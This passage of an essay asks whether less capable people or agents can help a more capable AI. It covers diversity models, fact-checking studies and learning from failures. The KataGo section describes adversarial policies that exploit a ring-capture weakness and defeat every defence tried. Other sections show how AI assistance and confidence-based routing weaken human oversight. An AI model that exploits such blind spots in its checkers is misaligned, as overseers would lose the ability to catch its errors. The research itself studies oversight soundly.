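These objections don't refute the simulation, because its agents don't meet the theorem's conditions. Every agent can get stuck at the second-highest point on the ring if it is more than twelve places from the highest. Thompson therefore objected to the simulation separately, arguing that random groups win because they are random, not because they are diverse. Hong and Page had measured diversity by comparing lists position by position. Groups that Thompson built to have the highest possible score on that measure did worse than the median random group.

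The problem is the measure, which counts the lists (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different although they contain the same steps. The philosopher Daniel Singer proposed instead counting the number of different steps in the whole group. By that count, the first pair covers three steps, while (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) cover six. Grim and colleagues, including Singer, built groups that covered as many steps as possible, and these clearly beat random ones. This answers the objection about randomness well. Daniel Kuehn defended the result on other grounds, and Grim and colleagues credit Kuehn with showing that the rest of Thompson's criticism does little to undermine political theorists' use of the result.

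That last claim is too generous to some of those uses. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, for example, has drawn on the result to argue that inclusive groups can outdo groups of experts on political questions, which are nothing like the model's random heights on a ring. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that Hong and Page's models cannot reliably show when diversity beats ability. The models do support the more modest claim that the best individuals don't always make the best group.

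### An agent with every step

Each agent so far has three steps, so even the best lacks nine of the twelve. A much more capable agent might have all twelve. This would be a case of containment, since that agent would have every method the others have.

Wherever such an agent stops, none of the twelve points ahead is higher, so no agent with steps between 1 and 12 can move from there. If it goes first in a relay, the others never move, and the group does exactly as well as the agent would alone. This follows from the steps alone, so it holds on every landscape, smooth or random.

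Other agents may still give the twelve-step agent a better starting point. Suppose it stands at a height of 50 and tries its longest step first. The point twelve places ahead has a height of 60, so it moves there, skipping a point of height 99 only three places ahead. Agents move only forwards, so it will not reach that point unless it goes all the way round the ring, and it might stop at 93. A much weaker agent whose first step is 3 would have landed on the 99. If the weaker agent had gone first, the group would have finished at 99 or higher.

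A weak agent that goes first can also do harm, by jumping over a peak that the strong agent would have found. A tournament removes that risk because the group takes the highest point that anyone reaches. The group therefore never finishes lower than the strong agent would have alone, and sometimes finishes higher.

Weaker agents can help the strong one only because it tries its steps in a fixed order and takes the first improvement it finds. The strong agent can take every step that a weaker agent can. If it tried several orders from the same starting point and kept the best result, it could find the 99 by itself, and others could only save it time. Thompson points out that the best program for this problem just checks every point. It needs 2,000 checks, and no group can find a better solution.

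An agent that is merely better on average, however, can still benefit from a less able person's help. Suppose the agent has eleven steps and lacks only 7. It will typically stop at a height of about 95, as the random groups with about eleven steps did. A person whose only step is 7 would stop at about 72 on average when working alone. But when the agent stops at 95, the person can check the one point that it could not, and that point will be higher up to 5% of the time. The person's low average doesn't affect this. They only need a step that the agent lacks and the ability to tell that the new point is higher.

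The twelve steps are also a complete set only if no other steps exist. If twenty people each bring one new step, from 13 to 32, at least one of them will find a point higher than 95 on a random landscape about 64% of the time. The full list of steps is known in the simulation, but nobody has such a list for medicine or mathematics, so nobody can be sure that an AI has every useful method, even if it has every method its human colleagues can name.

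### Yes-or-no questions

Search on a landscape needs many possible solutions, and a yes-or-no question has only two, so Duijf built a different model in *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*. The model has 13 or 17 independent sources of evidence, some more reliable than others. Each agent consults five sources and adopts the answer most of them support. Duijf compared teams of the nine most accurate agents with teams of nine agents who shared as few sources as possible.

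The teams deliberated by voting on their opinions, by pooling their evidence and counting each piece once, or by pooling it and counting a piece again whenever another member repeated it. The method made little difference. The experts won when the average source was right 55% or 60% of the time, and the diverse teams won when it was right 70% or 75% of the time. At 65% the result was close, and with 17 sources the winner depended on the method.

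Like Hong and Page's best agents, the experts were too similar to gain much from working together. They relied on the same few sources, so any two of them disagreed on at most a quarter of questions, and voting made the team at most 1.7 percentage points more accurate than its best member. The experts still beat a diverse team when they were individually far enough ahead. In the votes on opinions, the average expert had to lead the average member of the diverse team by about 8 percentage points.

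When teams pooled their evidence, the experts had the best nine sources and the diverse team had all of them. The experts still did better because Duijf's teams counted every source equally. When sources were right 55% of the time on average, the worst were right only 45% of the time. A team that knew this could treat a "yes" from such a source as weak evidence for "no". With all the sources and the right weights, the diverse team would do at least as well as the experts on average. The experts' advantage with pooled evidence therefore depends on the diverse team being unable to tell good sources from bad.

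Whether others can help a very capable agent depends on the same assumption. Nobody else in the model can add anything if the agent consults all 17 sources and weights them correctly. But if it consults only the best nine, each of the other eight still contains information unless that source is right exactly half the time.

### Settling too early

Diversity can also help by delaying agreement. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied communities of researchers who choose between two options, such as two treatments, and share their results. Each researcher always uses the treatment that currently looks better. Zollman found that communities agree sooner when everyone hears everyone else's results, but are more likely to agree on the worse treatment. A run of unlucky results can lead the whole community to abandon the better treatment, and then nobody collects the results that would correct the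 mistake. When results spread slowly, some researchers keep using the better treatment for longer. This temporary variety is called transient diversity.

Suppose an old treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 60%, but doctors don't yet know the second figure. If they all drop the new treatment when it cures fewer than 5 of the first 10 patients, they will abandon the better treatment about 17% of the time. If a few stubborn doctors keep using it until 50 patients have had it, and everyone abandons it only if it has cured fewer than 25, the chance falls to about 6%.

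*Better than Best* (Wu, 2023) found a similar effect without restricting communication. A hundred agents search among more than a million solutions, each made up of 20 yes-or-no choices that affect one another's value. They alternate between making small changes to their own solutions and copying their neighbours. In one community, agents copy the best solution they can see, while in the other they copy a randomly chosen solution that is better than their own. The first community improves faster, but the second ends up with better solutions.

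Wu explains this with five solutions, A to E, in rising order of quality. Small changes to B lead to D, and small changes to C lead to E. Agents who follow the "better" rule, copying any better solution, spread out over B and C and have time to explore around both. This spread can hurt them if they copy one another every round, because they may find D before E and all settle on D. When they copied less often, the "better" rule did best under every setting that Wu tried.

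In the most successful community in Wu's model, everybody follows the same rule. Its members think alike but work on different solutions. Wu calls this diversity of practice, as distinct from cognitive diversity. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* also covers the Hong-Page model, where the variety comes instead from the agents' different methods.

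One very capable agent could do this kind of exploring alone. It could keep a hundred solutions, improve each one separately, and only occasionally copy from one to another, as the computer running Wu's simulation does. In the medical example, it could decide in advance to try the new treatment on 50 patients. Huang found that even random errors can help, because they lead agents to solutions they would otherwise have ignored. Moderate errors raised the scores of both random and expert groups, as long as agents sometimes rechecked one another's findings, but large errors lowered them. A single agent could add some randomness to its own choices.

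Greater ability doesn't ensure that an agent will try options that seem worse. An agent that has all the results and always picks the option that currently looks best is like a community in which everyone hears every result at once, the arrangement that did worst in Zollman's model. It would need to give up some immediate success to learn more.

Human communities find it hard to sustain exploration because some people do the exploring and others benefit from it. When Wu mixed agents that explored with agents that copied the best solution, the copiers did better early on and then shared in the explorers' discoveries. An agent working on one long project of its own would do worse early on while it explored, but it would benefit later from what it found. An AI that advises many separate patients faces the same conflict as a human community, because each patient wants the treatment that looks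 best today.

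## Finding errors in a more capable system

A person who could never have produced an answer can sometimes show that it is wrong. Someone looking for the factors of 8,051 might divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and would succeed only at the twenty-third prime, 83. Checking that 8,051 = 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. If an AI answered 83 × 93, a child could reject it from the last digits, because 3 × 3 = 9 and 8,051 ends in 1.

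General claims are especially open to this kind of objection, because a single counterexample refutes them. In 1769 the mathematician Leonhard Euler conjectured that it takes at least five fifth powers to add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Lander and Parkin used a computer search to find that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Few mathematicians have been Euler's equal, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that his conjecture was wrong. Claims that something exists are harder to refute. One successful drug proves that some drug cures a disease, but refuting that claim would mean ruling out every drug.

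An outsider also has an advantage that doesn't depend on how hard the task is. A writer who leaves out the word "not" will often read the sentence as if the word were there, because they know what they meant. Another reader is more likely to notice the mistake, because they have only the words on the page.

These advantages help only under certain conditions. The checker must be able to see the error, which is impossible if it lies in data that only the AI has read. The checker must also not make the same mistake as the AI, as two students who learned from the same faulty textbook would. And someone must be able to tell a sound objection from an unsound one. If the objection is to an AI's answer for 83 × 93, anyone can quickly redo the multiplication. But when a doctor disagrees with an AI's diagnosis, finding out who was right may take an expensive test or years of waiting.

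### The weakness in Go programs

In a well-documented case from the board game Go, a very weak player exposed an error in a very strong one. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture each other's stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. The best programs have been far stronger than any human for years. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it looks ahead through possible continuations, and it plays better when it examines more positions.

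In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could look up what KataGo's network would play in any position. Its first successful trick led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The trick worked only when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all, and the team blocked it with a simple rule about passing. An attacker trained against the patched version then found a more serious weakness.

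The new attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo ran at a setting that made it much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour even on a powerful home computer. Yet the attacker plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it.

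The attacking program found this weakness by playing huge numbers of games, using about 14% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo. Professionals and enthusiasts had been playing and studying with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

But people could understand the weakness once they saw it. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone. The attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won just 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, but people have beaten both with the same strategy.

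The weakness was hard to repair. KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which an opponent was attacking a ring. By May 2023, KataGo won all 50 games in one test against the original attacker. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against this version, even when KataGo looked as far ahead as it had in the earlier tests.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and newly trained attackers beat all of them:

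- More practice against rings. A new attacker won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 version, even though KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker used an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, to win 91% of games against a version from December 2023 that looked ahead less far.
- Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence. The final version beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds. A fresh attacker won 81% of games against it, with less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended program.
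- A different kind of neural network. Tseng and colleagues built a professional-level Go program on a vision transformer, a design that processes the board differently from KataGo's. It also lost to ring attacks.

The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. People consider these differences minor and find all the variations about equally easy to defend against. KataGo learned to handle the variations it had trained against but lost to new ones. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness. A program that plays only against a copy of itself rarely meets an opponent that exploits its errors about rings, so training may never correct them.

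The case shows that an agent can be far better on average and still make mistakes that a novice could learn to avoid. It is weaker evidence that people would find such mistakes themselves, since they had missed this one in years of play. Go also makes objections unusually easy to judge, because the rules determine who has won.

### People checking an AI's facts

In most work, the critic can be wrong too. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied how to combine human and AI judgments when checking facts. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini models had given to users. An AI checker with a search engine judged each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was the majority answer, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave that answer. The researchers also recruited 475 people online, without selecting them for skill at fact-checking,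 and used an average of 5.5 human judgments per sentence. They compared the AI and human judgments with labels from high-quality human raters.

| Who decides | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| One person, on average | 75.1% |
| Majority of people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, or majority of people when the AI is unsure | 89.3% |
| The same, with people shown evidence from the AI | 91.3% |

The combined method used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62%, and the majority human verdict otherwise. That left 280 sentences to people. The AI was right on 60.5% of these and the people on 71.3%, so using the human verdicts added about 30 correct answers. Jain and colleagues picked 62% from the thresholds that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain on new sentences might be somewhat smaller.

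They also tested nine ways of helping people with the sentences the AI was unsure about. Only showing people the search results and quotations the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict, significantly raised accuracy. Where the AI's verdict was correct, this evidence raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 61.5% without the evidence and 64.0% with it, which was not a significant difference. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better where the verdict was right, but significantly worse than unaided people where it was wrong.

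When people saw only the evidence, their majority vote was correct on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the combination's overall accuracy to 91.3%. Practice may account for part of the improvement, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, people working without AI assistance had improved so much that the combination reached 90.3%. Showing people evidence then made no significant difference, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

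This method depends on the AI being unsure when it is wrong. The AI made about 236 mistakes on the full set, but only about 111 were among the 280 sentences sent to people. The combined method accepted the other 125 or so without a human check because the AI was confident about them.

### Choosing whose answer to use

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tried a wider range of tasks in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* and found it much harder to benefit from people's corrections. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Some questions were about facts, while others asked whether a model was lying or whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. For each question they took the most common answer among three people.

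The people were right on 62.5% of questions and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. The people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of questions (about 500), and the reverse was true on 15.5% (about 610). Someone who could always tell which of the two to believe would be right on 78.0%.

Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which models still failed, accepting a dataset only if a screening model scored below 70% on it. The most common reason for rejecting a dataset was that models already did too well on it. The screening model scored 95.8% on one such dataset, about detecting hidden vulnerabilities in code. The 12.7% is therefore not an estimate of how often people could correct AI across all its work.

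The people's mistakes did differ from the models'. On questions held out for testing, the error correlation between people and a model was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. Choosing perfectly between people and one of the models would have given 78.1% to 79.1% accuracy, compared with 74.9% for the two models. On these tasks, ordinary people were therefore more useful for second opinions than another leading model of similar accuracy. But this compares people with only one pair of models.

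A system gains from the people's answers only if it chooses them more often in the 500 cases where only the people are right than in the 610 where only Sonnet is right. Shi and colleagues tried rules that chose answers based on how confident the people and the models were, in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and other settings. Even the rule that did best on the test questions in each combination was, on average, 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better single source.

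The rules failed largely because confidence was a poor guide to correctness. If someone picked one of Sonnet's right answers and one of its wrong answers at random, its stated confidence would be higher for the right one about 73% of the time. In the same comparison for the three people's answers, agreement among them would be higher for the right one about 64% of the time. Chance would give 50% in both cases. Jain and colleagues had an easier problem because they had a single task and a confidence score that tracked accuracy fairly well.

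Help from the AI made people less likely to correct its errors. Without help, they were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. When Sonnet gave them three possible answers, each with a short reason, that fell to 20.6%. The share of all questions on which they could correct Sonnet therefore fell from 12.7% to about 7%. Their overall accuracy fell only from 62.5% to 61.7%, because they did better on the questions that Sonnet got right.

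The three answers appeared in random order and without Sonnet's confidence, to discourage people from defaulting to its top answer. This didn't work well. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on a lie-detection task and 16% of the time on a task about which of two replies a user had preferred.

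Shi and colleagues recruited the assisted and unassisted groups in separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random, so differences between the groups might explain part of the fall. But Jain and colleagues found the same pattern when they showed people the AI's reasoning and verdict. Shi and colleagues suggest showing people evidence without a verdict, or recording their judgment before they see the AI's advice.

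### False alarms

As an AI improves, a growing share of a checker's objections will be false alarms, even if the checker stays equally good. Suppose a person notices 80% of an AI's mistakes and wrongly objects to 5% of its correct answers. The table shows the results for 10,000 answers.

| AI's error rate | Mistakes caught | False alarms | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |
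| 5% | 400 | 475 | 46% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |

With this checker, false alarms outnumber correct ones once the AI's error rate falls below about 5.9%. The table probably overstates how well the checker performs, since the mistakes a very good AI still makes are likely to be harder to notice.

In the fact-checking study, the AI was right on about 92% of the sentences where it was confident, while the human majority was right on about 82% of them. The AI made only about 125 mistakes on these sentences, so when the majority disagreed with the AI, the majority could have been right at most about 125 times. The majority was wrong in at least about 166 of these disagreements, because the AI got about 166 more sentences right than the majority did.

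Whether checking is still worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how hard it is to investigate an objection. At an error rate of 0.1%, someone has to investigate about 63 objections to find one mistake. That may be worth the effort for software that flies an aircraft but not for restaurant recommendations.

False alarms matter much less when objections are easy to check. If a critic says that a program crashes on a certain input, anyone can run the program on that input and dismiss the objection if it doesn't crash. A weak critic can then be useful even if 99% of its objections are wrong. But if evaluating an objection takes as much skill as producing the original answer, someone has to do difficult work on every objection and may find that the critic was wrong, as specialists did when they re-examined several of GPT-6 Astra's physics answers.

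### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, a computer can do much of the checking. A mathematician or an AI can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, which spells out every step so precisely that a small, simple program can check whether each one follows from those before it. The program checks every step, including those a tired human might miss or skip as obvious. It works the same way whether the proof was written by a student or by an AI far more capable than any mathematician.

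Once a computer has checked a formal version of a proof, outside readers no longer need to confirm that the argument is valid. If the proof of a famous conjecture exists only in ordinary mathematical prose, experts may have to spend months reading it for gaps.

People can still help by checking whether the formal statement means what they think it does. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 as natural numbers gives 0, because natural numbers cannot be negative. A theorem involving subtraction might therefore be valid in Lean but different from the one the author had in mind. A less capable reader has a good chance of noticing this, since the statement of a theorem is usually much shorter than its proof.

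The same method can prove that a program meets a written specification, but not that the specification covers everything the program's users need. Formal proof cannot settle most questions, such as whether a patient has a particular disease or whether a research project is worth funding.

### Judging research without a checker

There is often no reliable way to check research on AI safety. Some researchers try to forecast dangers from AI systems that don't exist yet, and others try to detect deception, which requires working out what a model believes and intends. Judging such work still relies heavily on people's opinions.

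*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured whether AI systems can predict those opinions. A model wrote 135 proposals for safety research, each responding to one of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them judged the proposals for each question, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

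The researchers' first opinions were almost useless as a standard. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68% on judgments about which the first researcher was strongly confident. Some of the disagreements had been about whether a technique would work, while others arose because a researcher had misread the proposal. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time.

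Anthropic's Fable 5, which scored highest, agreed with the preferences 60% of the time, but only 48% when it did little reasoning before answering. The other models, including some of the strongest on other tests, scored close to 50%. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the test is only weak evidence of which model is better. On the 74 pairs whose proposals responded to different questions, Fable 5 agreed with 69% of the preferences. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with the researchers.

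They also identified some reasons for the low scores. Changing the order of the two proposals shifted some models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question it was written for, although they were instructed not to. When they weren't shown the question, their accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals responded to the same question. These look like real faults in judgment, because neither the order of the proposals nor the wording of a prompt makes a research idea better.

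Other disagreements are harder to interpret. The test measures agreement with researchers, so an AI that judged proposals better than they do would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. A model that scored reliably below 50% would tend to prefer what the researchers reject, which might mean that it has poor judgment or they do. A commenter on the forum LessWrong doubted that the researchers in *TASTE* had enough resources to reach a considered opinion. They had 90 minutes to score the proposals for five questions, or about six minutes per proposal, plus an hour of discussion.

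Results can settle such disagreements in some kinds of research. In the test by Jaffe and Sherburn, every attempt ended with a score, so the best model's win over the human experts did not depend on anyone's opinion. Doing the same for the proposals in TASTE would mean carrying out both projects in a pair and comparing what they achieved. That could take months, and people might still disagree about which project had made future AI safer.

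## What can be learned from others' mistakes

People can help a more capable system by correcting its mistakes. They may also help by making mistakes of their own, because others can learn from a mistake what fails and why. Giving a person's judgments negative weight in a combined estimate also makes some use of their errors, but doesn't explain them.

### Mill's case for hearing false opinions

The philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic argument that people can learn from others' mistakes in *On Liberty* (1859), which opposes silencing unpopular views. Two of Mill's reasons are that a suppressed opinion may be true, or may contain part of the truth that the accepted opinion leaves out. Mill then argues that even if the accepted opinion is the whole truth, people lose something if nobody contests it.

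The first premise is that, outside mathematics, the same facts usually have more than one possible explanation. For example, chemists once explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston, and later chemists explained it by oxygen. The second premise is that the reasons for a belief therefore include the reasons for rejecting its rivals. Mill thought these make up three-quarters of the case for any disputed opinion in morals, politics or religion. So anyone who "knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that". The third premise is that people must hear the rival view from someone who believes it, since a teacher who rejects it won't do it justice.

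Mill concluded that a false opinion is useful to people who hold the true one, because it helps them defend their belief and remember what it means. He thought that unopposed beliefs shrink to a few memorised phrases, and complained that hardly one Christian in a thousand judged their own conduct by the New Testament.

One objection is that ordinary people don't need to hear false opinions if experts can answer them. Mill replies that the experts must then hear the objections in their most difficult form, and that the objectors must be free to say when an answer fails. This reply justifies dissent for the experts' sake, but doesn't show that everyone else needs to hear it. If the expert is an AI, people who defer to it in the strong sense will hold many true opinions in the way Mill disliked.

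Mill also accepted that the number of undisputed truths would grow, and on the whole he welcomed it. Where a truth had no real opponents left, he wanted teachers to find a substitute, such as the questioning in Plato's dialogues or an invented "devil's advocate". His argument therefore requires a strong case for the false view, which sincere believers are the most reliable source of but not the only one. An AI could meet this requirement if it argued for phlogiston as well as the people who believed in it did.

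In this part of Mill's argument, others' mistakes help people better understand an answer that is already right. A mistake can make someone's answers more accurate only if it rules something out.

### What a failure rules out

Suppose a drug is safe up to some limit and harmful above it. Doctors have given doses of 2, 3 and 5 without harm. The limit is therefore at least 5, but it could be 6 or 600, and a thousand more safe doses of 5 or less would not change that.

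If a dose of 5 is safe and a dose of 8 harms a patient, the limit must lie between 5 and 8. If the harmful dose is 5.5 instead, the limit lies between 5 and 5.5, a range one-sixth as wide. The dose of 5.5 is a near miss, a failure that differs only slightly from a success.

A success can be as informative as a failure. Once doctors know that a dose of 5 is safe and a dose of 8 is harmful, learning that 7.5 is safe narrows the range as much as learning that 5.5 is harmful. But until at least one dose has proved harmful, doctors have no upper bound on the safe limit.

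A near miss is also hard to get on purpose. If the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 5 and 8, a trial of 5.5 has only a one-in-six chance of causing harm, but it leaves a range about 2.2 wide on average. A trial of 6.5, the middle of the range, always leaves a range of 1.5, so someone who cared only about information would choose it.

Near misses can also identify the cause of a failure. If the patient harmed by a dose of 5.5 was also much older than the others and was taking a second drug, doctors can't tell which difference caused the harm. In 1970, the computer scientist Patrick Winston used this idea in a program that learned what an arch is from descriptions of toy blocks. After showing it an arch, Winston could show it the same blocks with the two uprights touching, labelled as not an arch, and the program would infer that the uprights must stand apart. If the second structure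 had also lacked a top, the program could not have identified which fault disqualified it.

In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that some things are impossible to learn from correct examples alone. He was studying languages, which he treated as sets of strings of symbols. A learner sees one example after another and guesses the language after each. It succeeds if it eventually guesses the right language and never changes its guess again, even if it can't tell that it has finished.

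The drug example illustrates the proof. Suppose doses are whole numbers, and the limit may be any number or may not exist. The learner sees only safe doses, in any order and with any number of repeats, and every safe dose appears eventually. Someone keeps showing it a dose of 1 until it guesses that the limit is 1. If it never does, it fails in the case where 1 is the limit. Once it does, they show it a dose of 2 until it guesses 2, and so on. A learner that passes all these tests keeps raising its guess forever, so it never settles on "no limit", even if that is true.

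With labelled failures, a simple rule always works. The learner guesses "no limit" until it sees a harmful dose, and after that it guesses the highest safe dose it has seen so far. Gold proved that a learner who sees only correct examples cannot learn any collection of languages that contains every finite language and at least one infinite one. A learner who also sees incorrect examples, labelled as such, can learn much larger collections, including every language described by a context-free grammar, the kind programmers use to define programming languages.

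Children seem to learn to speak with little correction, so some researchers took the theorem as evidence that children are born with knowledge that narrows the possibilities. Johnson (2004) notes that views differ about what the theorem shows. The theorem allows the examples to come in the least helpful order possible. When examples are a random sample, the absence of some kinds is evidence too. If the limit were 6, the chance that 100 doses drawn at random from the safe range would all be 5 or less is about one in 80 million. Language models learn grammar in a similar way, mostly from ordinary text in which nobody has labelled the mistakes. But doctors choose doses well within the range they trust, not at random, so the absence of high doses from their records doesn't show that high doses are harmful.

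### Failures that people see and failures they don't

Failures can be missing from records because the firms that failed no longer exist. Jerker Denrell, in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), argues that this gives people false beliefs about what makes companies succeed. Suppose 100 firms take a big risk and 100 play safe. Half of the risk-takers gain $20 million each, and the other half lose $20 million each and close. The cautious firms all break even. Both strategies average zero, but someone who studies only the surviving firms will find that the risk-takers made $20 million each and the cautious firms made nothing.

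In an article for Stanford's business school, Krakovsky (2004) describes how Denrell got the idea. A seminar speaker was praising serial entrepreneurs for persisting after early failures and winning over sceptics. Denrell thought people would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly, because losing a great deal on a bad idea takes persistence and other people's money. Some experts on "best practices" later told Denrell they had not looked at failures because they were interested in success.

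Companies and scientists publicise their successes more readily than their failures, so an AI that learns from what people publish will have the same gap in its evidence as human readers do. Greater ability can help the AI allow for the missing cases, but it can't recover the details of a failed project that nobody wrote down.

Failures within a hospital are harder to overlook. *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) studied 71 heart surgeons in Massachusetts over ten years, as they took up a new kind of bypass operation on a beating heart. An operation counted as a failure if the patient died in hospital afterwards, which happened in about 3% of the 6,516 operations, or roughly 200.

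Surgeons did better as their colleagues' failures accumulated. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of failures by others at the same hospital was associated with a 37.5% improvement in a surgeon's results, after adjustment for the patients' health. A similar increase in the surgeon's own failures was associated with results that were 76% worse. Surgeons with more past successes, or with colleagues who had failed more, seemed better able to learn from their own failures. KC and colleagues suggest that people don't study their own failures because they blame them on bad luck, but attribute other people's failures to what those people did.

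The finding about colleagues' failures is statistically significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. There is also no record of what the surgeons knew about one another's operations. A hospital might have changed its procedures after several deaths, which would have improved everyone's results even if no surgeon had learned from a colleague. Failures at other hospitals had no significant effect, which is consistent with either explanation. Questions about the data in other papers by Gino later led some of Gino's co-authors to set up Many Co-Authors, a project that reports where the data for Gino's joint papers came from.

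*Vicarious Learning Without Knowledge Differentials* (Park and Puranam, 2024) found in computer simulations that learning from others can help even when nobody starts with superior knowledge. In the simulations, it made up for weaknesses in learning by doing, such as giving up on a good method after a run of bad luck.

### Wrong answers as training for language models

Developers usually train language models on good answers first and introduce bad ones only late in training. To find out what each kind contributes, Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, made two versions of Mistral-7B, a small model. They trained one on school science questions with the right answers, and the other on the same questions with wrong answers taken from the multiple-choice options. For "Which substance is a compound?", the first version was trained on "table salt" and the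 second on "salt water". To answer a new question, they combined the two versions, picking the option with the highest probability under the first relative to the second.

Mistral-7B scored 60% before this training and 66% after training on all 6,615 right answers. The combined system scored 81%. Most of its advantage came from the first few hundred wrong answers. Doubling the wrong answers from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 percentage points, while doubling the right answers added less than one point on average. The system did about as well when neither version had trained on right answers.

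The system learned the most from near misses. Wrong options from the same question helped more than answers borrowed from other science questions. Even with unrelated phrases, such as "is playing the piano", the system reached 70%.

Wrong answers helped more than right ones, which is strange because in a question with four options, a right answer rules out three of them and a wrong answer rules out only one. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that a few hundred wrong answers can't have taught the model much science. They think it already had the knowledge and that the wrong answers taught it to separate true statements from merely plausible ones. The result with unrelated phrases supports this view, since those phrases contain no science. If the explanation is right, mistakes can help even under containment, when the learner already knows everything the others know.

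The experiment used models that are very small by current standards, and the method chooses between given options rather than writing answers. On a second test, in which models choose the best ending for a passage, accuracy rose from 83% to 96%. But a language model wrote that test's incorrect endings, so the system may partly have learned to recognise machine-written text.

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a model to produce near misses in mathematics, rewarding it most for solutions that looked sound but reached a wrong answer. Such a solution might assume that every number divisible by both 4 and 6 is divisible by 24, which is false for 12. The researchers then trained three other models to prefer correct solutions to these plausible wrong ones.

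Plausible mistakes worked better than the alternatives, but the gains were small. The three models had already had ordinary training that rewards right answers. Training on plausible mistakes raised their average scores across seven tests by a further 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, although the average improvement given in the paper's abstract is 2.03%. Three other ways of using wrong solutions lowered every model's average score, in one case by nearly four points, which suggests that mistakes that are too easy to spot can make a model worse.

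A model's past mistakes may also be more useful for choosing which correct examples to show it than as examples themselves. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success*, tested GPT-3.5, a much older model. Before each question, they showed it one right and one wrong example and told it to avoid the mistake. This never worked better than showing it two right examples, and it worked worse on four of the seven sets of questions. In another version, they looked up similar questions that the model had previously got wrong, and showed it correct solutions to questions like those. On all seven sets, this worked better than showing it the two right examples most similar to the new question, though right examples chosen at random did about as well on several sets.

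### When the learner is very capable

The surgeons were learning a new operation, and the models had a lot of room to improve. A very capable AI may have less use for other people's mistakes, partly because it can make and learn from its own.

In *Beyond Outcome Feedback*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attempt simulated household, shopping and science tasks several times each. The agents then compared their better and worse attempts and wrote down lessons. They compared how each attempt had gone as well as how it ended, since an agent may do well until the last few steps and still fail. When the agents could consult these lessons, the average success rate rose from 58% to 85% for one model and from 57% to 85% for another. The agents improved without learning from anyone else's mistakes, and their own failures explain only part of the gain, because the lessons also drew on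 their successes.

Crude mistakes also teach a capable learner very little. If an AI already knows that the safe limit is between 5 and 5.5, it learns nothing about the limit from a doctor who harms a patient with a dose of 8. Only a failure below 5.5 would narrow the range, and the people most likely to try such a dose know nearly as much as the AI. There will be fewer such people as AI improves.

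Real failures also harm people. Even if the Massachusetts surgeons did learn from their colleagues' failures, each of those failures was a patient's death. It would be wrong to let a worse surgeon operate for the sake of the lesson. We can learn from failures, which is a good reason to record the ones that happen anyway, but not to let people make mistakes that an AI would have prevented.

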